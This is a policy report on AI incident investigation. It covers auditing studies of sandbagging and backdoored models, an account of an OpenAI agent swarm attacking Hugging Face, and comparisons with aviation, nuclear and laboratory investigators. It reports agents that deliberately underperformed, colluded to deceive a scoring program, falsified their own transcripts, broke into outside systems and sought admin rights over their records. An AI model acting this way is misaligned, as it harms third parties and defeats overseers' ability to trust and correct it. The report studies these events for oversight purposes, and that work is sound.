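Investigators can fine-tune a model to find out whether it has an ability that it doesn't normally show. This is particularly useful if the model did something that the developer's tests had found it couldn't do, or if it doesn't repeat the incident in reruns.

In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly and accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. They then got another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models. For each test they tried, they took a single question that the model had struggled with, trained the model on a correct answer written by Claude, and ran the test again. Cedar improved so much that the auditors identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the harmless models, but they dropped their correct accusation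 against the other sandbagger, Oak, and finished with two of the five right.

Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on those. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Giving Oak the secret trigger that unlocked its full performance raised its score by only about 13 points, so the training had apparently also taught it something. One of the harmless models also gained 10 points on a science test.

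Fine-tuning is therefore a good way to estimate how capable a model could be, but a poor way to prove that it was holding back. An agency could reasonably order stronger safeguards because scores jumped after fine-tuning, but it would need more evidence to accuse a developer of submitting tests on a model it had trained to underperform.

Taylor and colleagues created the underperformance through training, and they warn that it may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops without such training. The AI Security Institute says the method may not work for messy, open-ended tasks, because perfect demonstrations of them are hard to write. After an incident, investigators may already have a demonstration, since the transcript records a successful attack. But training the model on it might just teach the model that attack.

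### Black-box methods often do better

If Casper and colleagues are right, auditors with more access should find more. Researchers have since tested this by training models to hide something and comparing methods for finding it.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender. An AI auditor then had to guess the secret. It did best with prefilling, a black-box method in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Two white-box methods, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, also helped, but less.

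*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, gave a similar result. The researchers built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

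| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and sampling of the user's side of the conversation, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

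Steering did badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Other white-box tools were more useful, but only for some models. On the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received milder training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with tougher training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Whether these tools help can therefore depend on how the developer trained the model, which an agency may not know.

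The agent also misused good evidence. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one.

This makes the results less discouraging for incident investigators, who already know what the model did and usually have some idea why. White-box tools might well be more useful to them than to an auditor searching for an unknown fault. *AuditBench* didn't test this. It also used an AI investigator and mainly one base model, so the results could differ with human experts or other models.

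*Pando* (2026), another benchmark, helps explain when looking inside a model is worthwhile. When a model explained its decisions faithfully, black-box questioning was at least as good as every white-box method. Gradient-based methods helped when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one. An agency could therefore start by testing whether the model's stated reasons affect what it does, since white-box work probably won't add much if they do.

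The term "black-box" is slightly misleading here, because many customers can't write the start of a model's answer or have the model continue raw text without the chat format. An agency should ask for these controls before it asks for activations, because they are less of a burden on the developer and revealed more in these experiments.

Casper and colleagues argue that wider access makes better audits possible, and the sandbagging game supports them. In that game, black-box methods missed Cedar, while probes and fine-tuning both identified it. But auditors with wider access have often failed to get better results.

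### Training data and training records

An investigator can have a model's weights without knowing what the developer trained it on. Casper and colleagues call access to training data, code and internal documents "outside-the-box" access. This access is the most direct way to find out where a behaviour came from.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could uncover a model's hidden objective. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which are automated scorers that stand in for human judgement during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, the model had learned that these scorers gave higher scores to answers that ended with a film recommendation. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective.

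Some teams had access to both the weights and the training data, and the others had access to neither. The game can't show which of the two made the difference, so it isn't proof that auditors need the weights.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs, compared with 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

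The two kinds of evidence may work best together. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model and trained it not to confess, until simple black-box methods no longer revealed its objective. They found a feature that was active both when the model exploited flaws and when it read the training documents describing them. Such a feature could lead an investigator from a strange action to the data behind it. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and they didn't test whether auditors would understand what it meant.

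In the port incident, an agency would first search the training data for episodes in which the model came across and used somebody else's credentials. It would then check the training records for how the developer's scoring system had rated those episodes. If they received high scores, training may have taught the model that using such credentials was acceptable. METR wanted a similar search after the Hugging Face attack.

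The agency should look for descriptions of the behaviour as well as examples of it. *AuditBench* instilled the behaviour in half of its models by training them on 40,000 invented documents that only described it. A model trained this way behaved as described when told that it was the one in the documents. News stories or research papers about AI agents that steal passwords could in principle have some similar effect, though the experiment used far more concentrated material than a model would normally see.

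Suspicious training data didn't necessarily cause the behaviour, since a large training set probably contains examples of almost everything. The agency should check whether the behaviour appeared in snapshots from before the model was trained on that data. Better still, the developer could take an early snapshot and continue its training twice, once with the suspicious data and once without. This is expensive for a large model, but testing a smaller one might be enough to show whether the explanation is plausible.

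### Can interpretability explain a decision?

Ortega wanted white-box access only to speed up black-box work, because interpretability tools in 2025 could not reliably provide what he called a "decision rationale" for a model's output.

The tools have since become much easier to use. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder uses two models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. An agency could use either tool to get a readable account of the port agent's activations before the agent logged in.

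But a readable account may still be wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the training of natural language autoencoders doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that with one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle's stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones, so a court that relied on the stated confidence could easily be misled. The probabilities that the oracle gave to a fixed set of confidence labels were a more useful measure.

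Developers have used these methods on their own models, but it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. Anthropic says an agent with interpretability tools found notable behaviours in real models, but the findings it reported in its assessment of Claude 4 came from a different agent, which worked by holding large numbers of conversations.

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models whose behaviour they already knew. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging for the audit as a whole, but it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage, because nobody had trained these three to hide theirs.

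Ortega's doubts about decision rationales still seem justified, but white-box access can do more than speed up black-box work, as the probes and fine-tuning did with Cedar.

Investigators should treat what they find inside a model as a lead and confirm it by rerunning the unaltered model. A steered or fine-tuned model is in effect a different model, and a developer's lawyers would raise that objection.

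### When to ask for white-box access

Most incidents probably don't justify white-box access. If an attacker used a jailbreak, the log is complete, and the harmful behavior recurs when investigators rerun the prompts, then API access with logits and prefilling should be enough to establish the cause. White-box work would take up the time of scarce experts and might only speed up the search for similar jailbreaks.

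The case for white-box access is much stronger when an agent caused harm without an attacker and its reasoning text doesn't explain what it did. Gradients can suggest which part of the input mattered, and activations can suggest whether the model had registered a warning. An agency should also ask for fine-tuning access when the model can't or won't repeat in testing what it clearly did during the incident.

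Gradient access is worth requesting when the agency has to decide whether a fix is good enough, especially if other developers rely on the same safeguard. If the agency doubts that the developer has supplied the right model, it needs to compare the weights themselves, which its staff could do on the developer's premises. For nearly everything else, it can run its tests on the developer's servers without taking a copy of the model.

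An agency should treat training data and weights as separate requests. Even if it has no use for the weights, it has good reason to ask for the data if the same behaviour turns up among unrelated customers or first appears in a new version of the model. If it suspects that somebody planted the behaviour, it should ask for both, because the trigger may be a phrase that no tester would think to type.

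## What outside investigators received after the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a published set of hacking exercises that other researchers developed. The agents were supposed to work separately. On the evening of 8 July, some that were stuck on their tasks began exchanging messages, and a growing group then looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. On 11 July, hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face, which cut them off two days later.

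Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI then voluntarily let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the nonprofit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They did not represent a government and could not force OpenAI to share anything it chose to withhold.

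### METR's list and what OpenAI provided

METR published a list of what it thinks investigators need on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The left-hand column below follows The Decoder's account of that list.

| What METR thought investigators would need | What Wijk and colleagues received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not of the unreleased model behind the other 95% or so |
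| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning text, and over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar episodes | None, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
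| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes | None, for the same reason |

METR also saw a use for narrower inquiries that would give the public basic facts sooner than a full investigation could. Its work at OpenAI was one of these narrower inquiries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted in advance that METR had been explicit about this.

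### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues originally planned to be at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for studying how the attackers behaved, but not for estimating what share of the agents became attackers, because agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to be selected.

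On 5 August, OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days so it could answer their questions about the data and let them run more experiments. Their second draft still described the data as incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again on 15 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts. This time it had searched for every ExploitGym agent that used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. This set and the earlier one overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in total.

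The additional visits corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had seen "PHASEONE" throughout the messages and assumed it meant a stage of a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it usually referred to a single agent, which had assigned hundreds of tasks to others. If they had published after two days, they might have missed one of the main organisers.

The investigators also checked how complete the new data was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages from that week. However, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and OpenAI said it could not supply a timestamp for each action with the time and computing power available. The investigators had to estimate the timestamps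 and tested their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved for them.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read all this material in six days, and the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts had averaged 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would have taken nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. OpenAI also had to switch off the model's cybersecurity filters because they had interfered with the analysis. The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. An agency doing similar work would need a comparable budget or a developer willing to cover the cost.

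Relying on an AI model also caused problems. One of the analysing agents overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so the write-up of one episode did not make clear that the attacking agent had been malicious and deceptive. In total, the analysing agents produced well over a thousand pages, far too many for three people to check thoroughly.

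GPT-5.6 Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, because it had taken part in the attack and had cooperated with other agents in work it knew was unwanted. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught them. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would be unlikely to want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An agency could run an openly available model on its own computers, though the analysis would probably be somewhat worse.

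### What the access established

The investigators' main finding is that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures are fairly reliable because the investigators could compare the messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They also found that the attack spread very quickly. When it began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in.

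The transcripts also changed the explanation for the attack. Early reports, including The Decoder's, described an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. Many were already convinced, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires.

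Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report them, would probably be more useful than keeping the answers out of reach, because agents that believe a task has no honest solution will still have a reason to cheat. OpenAI could have concentrated on that if the agents had wanted the answers.

The evidence for this motive is the agents' own reasoning text. Many agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but that they would join because it would help the others. Reasoning text can omit things that influenced a model, and the investigators could not check for such omissions by rerunning the model that most of the agents ran on.

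Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the falsifications they saw were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases and more skilful falsifications would be harder to notice. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their records.

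The reasoning that investigators saw included the goal of deceiving the scoring program but did not mention deceiving people. The agents assumed that the program would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI had never set up this check. Nobody could have learned from the transcripts alone that the check did not exist, so an investigator also needs to know how the developer set up the test.

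The falsified transcripts also raise doubts about the remaining records. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted a significant number of messages, but could not rule it out. The transcripts do match one outside account, Hugging Face's report that it had cut the agents off on 13 July.

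### Questions that stayed closed

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems and ended with the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which led to one of the most useful findings, that impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat.

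The agreement excluded several other questions that METR had wanted investigators to ask. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had reached, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate.

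These limits kept the investigators from testing at least one lead. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents were so ready to accept assignments from strangers on a message board. The investigators could only note this as a possibility, because testing it would have required examining the training records and ideally comparing versions of the model with and without that training.

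They also could not query the unreleased model, which OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" after the incident. Shutting down a model that had just attacked another company was reasonable, but it meant nobody could use the model to rerun the incident. Encryption suggests that OpenAI still has the weights, so an agency might be able to have the model restored in a secure environment.

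The dates also excluded earlier and later activity. Agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had found compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, but the investigators were not asked to determine whether agents had used the same board to attack other targets.

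Researchers later found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) describes the discovery and says that, according to the researchers, the company knew of the activity by June. If so, much of the activity took place before the investigation's starting date, and even complete records of the second week of July would not have revealed it.

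OpenAI also published its own report on the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. Their investigation is therefore not evidence for claims that appear only in that report, such as OpenAI's 100-fold result for its production harness. They learned a lot about what the agents did and something about the circumstances that encouraged it, but very little about why the model had become willing to behave this way, which is the main question a root cause analysis would aim to answer.

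### The dispute over independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators kept the right to describe the scope and terms of their work in general. They quoted over 100 passages of reasoning text in a private version for OpenAI. The company allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model.

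The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. This safeguard is useful because readers can tell whether the investigators think something significant is missing, even if they can't find out what it is. But it covers only the questions the investigators were allowed to ask.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also made corrections and changes in emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

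Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They pointed out that OpenAI had brought them in during its own inquiry, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided more data when asked.

Several politicians were much more critical. The Office of Representative Casar objected in a letter that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release. Blumenthal's letter cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data for only one week. He asked the company to say by 24 September whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests and whether they had seen the complete logs. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had left many important details out of its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which also described the outside investigation as incomplete and limited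 in scope.

Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face had gone to the police and several state attorneys general had shown an interest, but the two experts said no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR.

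As the critics say, OpenAI chose the dates, had to approve every question and could veto the publication of details. The investigators' account of what happened on the message board is still credible, because they tested whether their data was complete, said where it was not, and reported findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But their report is not evidence that OpenAI understood the cause or had fixed it, which they never claimed.

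Official investigators would not necessarily have learned more. They could have insisted on earlier records and training data, but they would still have needed people who could interpret 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI's staff would probably have been more guarded. The voluntary investigation began about a week after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and an agency that had to negotiate or litigate over access might have taken much longer to start.

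### METR's testimony to the Senate

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September before a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee and argued that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had been observed to do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators therefore heard about the attack from METR, which knew only what OpenAI had shown it.

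Painter told them that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the test, and that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. Liu quotes him as saying that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas the investigators' report refers to "tens of thousands". The discrepancy affects the proportion of agents that joined the attack, but not the number. About 7% took part if there were 10,000 agents, and a little over 2% if there were 30,000.

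He also urged the government and companies to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what incidents have occurred. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reported that several senators supported more public reporting of incidents, but that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Another witness, Apollo Research head Marius Hobbhahn, said that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that people could not fully understand, and that there was no reliable technical solution. Blumenthal made a related complaint about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and had itself described as "less monitorable". Wijk and colleagues learned the agents' goals largely by reading their reasoning. If a later model's reasoning is unreadable, investigators could receive just as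 many transcripts and learn much less from them.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation.

OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

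OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its inquiry had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but it did not say what the breach was.

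Korbak says OpenAI told him, only in conversation and without details, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

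Neither side has published enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the Journal's first report did not connect the dismissals with the Hugging Face investigation, so the main evidence for a link is Korbak's account of what he was told. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since a company can reasonably forbid its staff to share model designs through private messages.

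Even so, the dismissals could make the next investigation harder. Wijk and colleagues relied on nine researchers who were willing to explain the data and describe what they had seen. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job after working with METR may well answer more cautiously, even if he was dismissed for another reason. Investigators and developers would do well to agree in writing, before any interviews, on what staff may discuss and through which channels.

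### Later access at Anthropic and OpenAI

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR. So far, it has not done so. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research carried out the test and found several new weaknesses. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI again removed some of the findings.

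Anthropic went further in October, announcing that METR's staff would receive "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware, internal tools and systems. Its employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model designs, which the company considers especially likely to leak. An arrangement like this could save a lot of time after an incident, because the investigators would already know the systems and the people. But an investigator may need to know how a model was built to explain its behaviour, and OpenAI, for similar confidentiality reasons, withheld details of how it had trained its unreleased model.

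METR has also recently reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. It published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. In both, METR examined Anthropic's assessment of its own risks rather than reconstructing an incident. Anthropic still gives access voluntarily, and it decides which categories of information to exclude.

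## How aviation, nuclear and laboratory investigators get evidence

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. US agencies that investigate plane crashes, oversee nuclear plants and inspect laboratories holding dangerous germs have legal rights to evidence, and Ortega models his proposed AI regime on them.

He calls these industries and frontier AI "security-critical" because the worst accident in each could kill thousands of people within months. For nuclear power, he cites a 1975 estimate of 3,000 deaths soon after the worst reactor accident. For AI, he had to rely on predictions because, as he accepted in 2025, the systems then in public use did not appear very dangerous. If the predictions are right, the comparison is a good argument for giving an agency strong powers, but it isn't evidence that methods developed for wreckage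 and reactors would reveal why a model misbehaved.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section allows NTSB investigators to enter an accident site and do anything necessary to investigate, once they have shown their credentials and a written notice. They can also inspect any related record during reasonable hours.

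The law requires people to preserve an aircraft involved in an accident and lets them move it only as the board's regulations allow. Anyone who breaks this rule faces a civil penalty. The board alone decides how to test the wreckage, who carries out each test and who may watch. This control matters because a test can destroy the part being tested.

In 2024, Congress also gave the National Transportation Safety Board the power to demand recorders and recorded information from operators, manufacturers and their suppliers. These companies must also explain how to read the recordings and supply the design data the board needs to run its own physics-based simulations of the accident. If a witness or company ignores a subpoena, the U.S. Code lets the board go to a federal court, which can treat continued refusal as contempt.

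The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees for roughly 2,000 aviation cases and 500 others a year, according to its *The Party System*. It copes partly by making other organisations "parties" to an investigation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is automatically a party to aviation cases, and the board chooses the rest for their expertise. After an engine failure, for example, it might bring in the manufacturer's engineers to explain the design and the airline's mechanics to explain the maintenance records.

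Party representatives accept strict conditions by signing the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. They may not withhold relevant information, and they need permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation. The board excludes lawyers and insurers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Parties to the investigation* section adds that, where practicable, a company should not send someone who was directly involved in the accident.

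A manufacturer could still try to steer the investigation away from its product, so parties only help collect the facts, and the board's staff analyse them separately. Each working group signs its notes, and members can record their objections. Parties can also propose findings, which the board publishes. In return for helping, a manufacturer learns early about a defect it may need to fix in other aircraft.

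The board can recommend fixes but can't order them. It sends its recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation, who must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply. After the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, the FAA raised the minimum flying time for co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500, by Ortega's figures.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

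The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets much of its access through the licences that plants need. According to FindLaw's copy of the federal rule, licence holders must open their records, premises and activities to inspection. Once inspectors assigned to a plant have passed the usual identity, security and safety checks, they get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. The plant must give them a free private office, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

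The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. According to the NRC, they read control-room logbooks, watch repairs and ask employees about safety concerns. When something goes wrong, they make the agency's first assessment, already knowing the equipment and the staff. After a significant event, the NRC can send a special inspection team, an augmented inspection team or an incident investigation team to establish the causes.

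The NRC launched its resident inspector programme a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, although Ortega presents it as a response to the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the programme to a trial that began in 1974. The accident sped up its expansion, from 20 inspectors in 1978 to inspectors at every operating site by 1981. But NRC figures show only 40 inspectors in place at the end of September 1979, against a goal of 49, partly because the agency had sent staff to deal with Three Mile Island.

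Inspectors who spend years at one plant could become too friendly with its staff, so the NRC limits each posting to seven years and discourages inspectors from joining employees' social activities. The programme also needs continued funding. In March, the NRC (2026) approved changes that should cut routine inspection hours by about 38%, although every plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. Before the approval, an NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems the plants had missed.

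Before an incident, a resident inspector at an AI company would know where the logs were and whom to ask. METR's staff may learn the same things at Anthropic, but only if Anthropic invites them in, whereas a nuclear plant has to admit its inspectors.

### Unannounced laboratory inspections

The Federal Select Agent Program oversees laboratories that possess certain dangerous germs and toxins, and had 226 registered organisations at the end of 2023. The program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections* sets out a rule that lets inspectors, without notice, visit any site where regulated work takes place and copy the related records. Inspectors often do not need to arrive unannounced, and the program's *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018) describes visits that officials arrange with the laboratory in advance.

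An AI agency could use surprise visits to check whether a developer was keeping the logs it had promised to keep, or whether a filter was running. A laboratory inspector can open a freezer and compare its contents with the inventory, but an AI inspector would learn almost nothing from looking at servers. The inspector would need a working account on the developer's systems and enough practice to find things without help. Both would have to be in place before the visit, because asking for them on arrival would remove most of the surprise.

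Unlike crash investigations, these inspections mainly establish whether a laboratory is following the rules. They are therefore a better model for checking a developer's safeguards and records than for finding out why an agent attacked another company.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried a much weaker arrangement for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up under a 2021 executive order, brought together officials and private-sector experts to review major cyber incidents. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

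A board that relies on voluntary cooperation can learn a lot from a willing company, as the investigators at OpenAI did, but it can do little if a company refuses to cooperate or avoids an awkward question. The Cyber Safety Review Board also depended on the department that appointed its members. Congress gave the NTSB its powers by statute, which makes them harder for a department to remove. An AI investigation body would need the same protection if its findings might embarrass the government as well as a developer.

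### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI investigators have a large advantage over the NTSB because a model can be copied exactly. The agency, an outside evaluator and the developer could all run the same test repeatedly without using up the evidence. The NTSB has only one wreck and cannot repeat the crash to see how often the engine fails.

A developer can change or withdraw its model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. An AI law could follow the aviation rule on wreckage and require the developer to preserve a snapshot of the model as soon as it discovers an incident, without waiting for an order. The developer could still take the model out of service, just as the NTSB's rules allow people to move wreckage when they have good reason.

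AI systems also have no standard recorder. Airliners carry recorders designed to survive a crash, but each AI developer decides what to log and how long to keep it. The closest equivalent to a flight recorder would be logs in a common format, stored where the agent can't write to them. Investigators would still need the developer's help to understand the logs, as they did with the "PHASEONE" messages at OpenAI. A power like the NTSB's to demand an explanation of recorded data would therefore be as useful in AI investigations as the power to demand the data.

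The most serious difference is that engineers understand aircraft much better than anyone understands large AI models. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and recognise the marks of metal fatigue, but nobody can calculate from a model's training data whether it will break into another company's servers. The NTSB may therefore be able to simulate a crash from design data, while AI investigators need the model itself. Even after rerunning it thousands of times, investigators may learn when the behaviour occurs but not how it arose.

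An AI agency might have to accept less certainty. The NTSB itself may settle for a "probable cause", and it has to explain a delay to Congress only if a report takes more than two years. A developer could replace its best model several times in that time. It would also make sense for the agency to copy the board's practice of issuing urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation.

Nuclear and laboratory inspectors inspect organisations that need a licence or registration to operate, while the NTSB can get evidence from any company connected with an accident, including a supplier. A government that didn't want to license AI developers could still adopt the NTSB's approach. It would probably need to, because a cloud host or tool supplier may hold records that the developer lacks.

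### Candour and the use of evidence

Developers may write less candidly if they expect a victim's lawyers to read their documents. A cautious legal department might shorten the list of defeaters in a national security case because, after an incident, the list could look like proof that the company knew about the danger.

The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how a federal court in Washington state applied this rule in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, striking out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

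The rule doesn't keep the underlying facts out of court. The NTSB warns party representatives that factual information from an investigation may be used in litigation. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* concludes that courts may admit, at most, the factual portions of the board's reports. Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. A judge may release one to a litigant only after listening to it in private and deciding that a fair trial requires its release, and must then restrict who else can have it.

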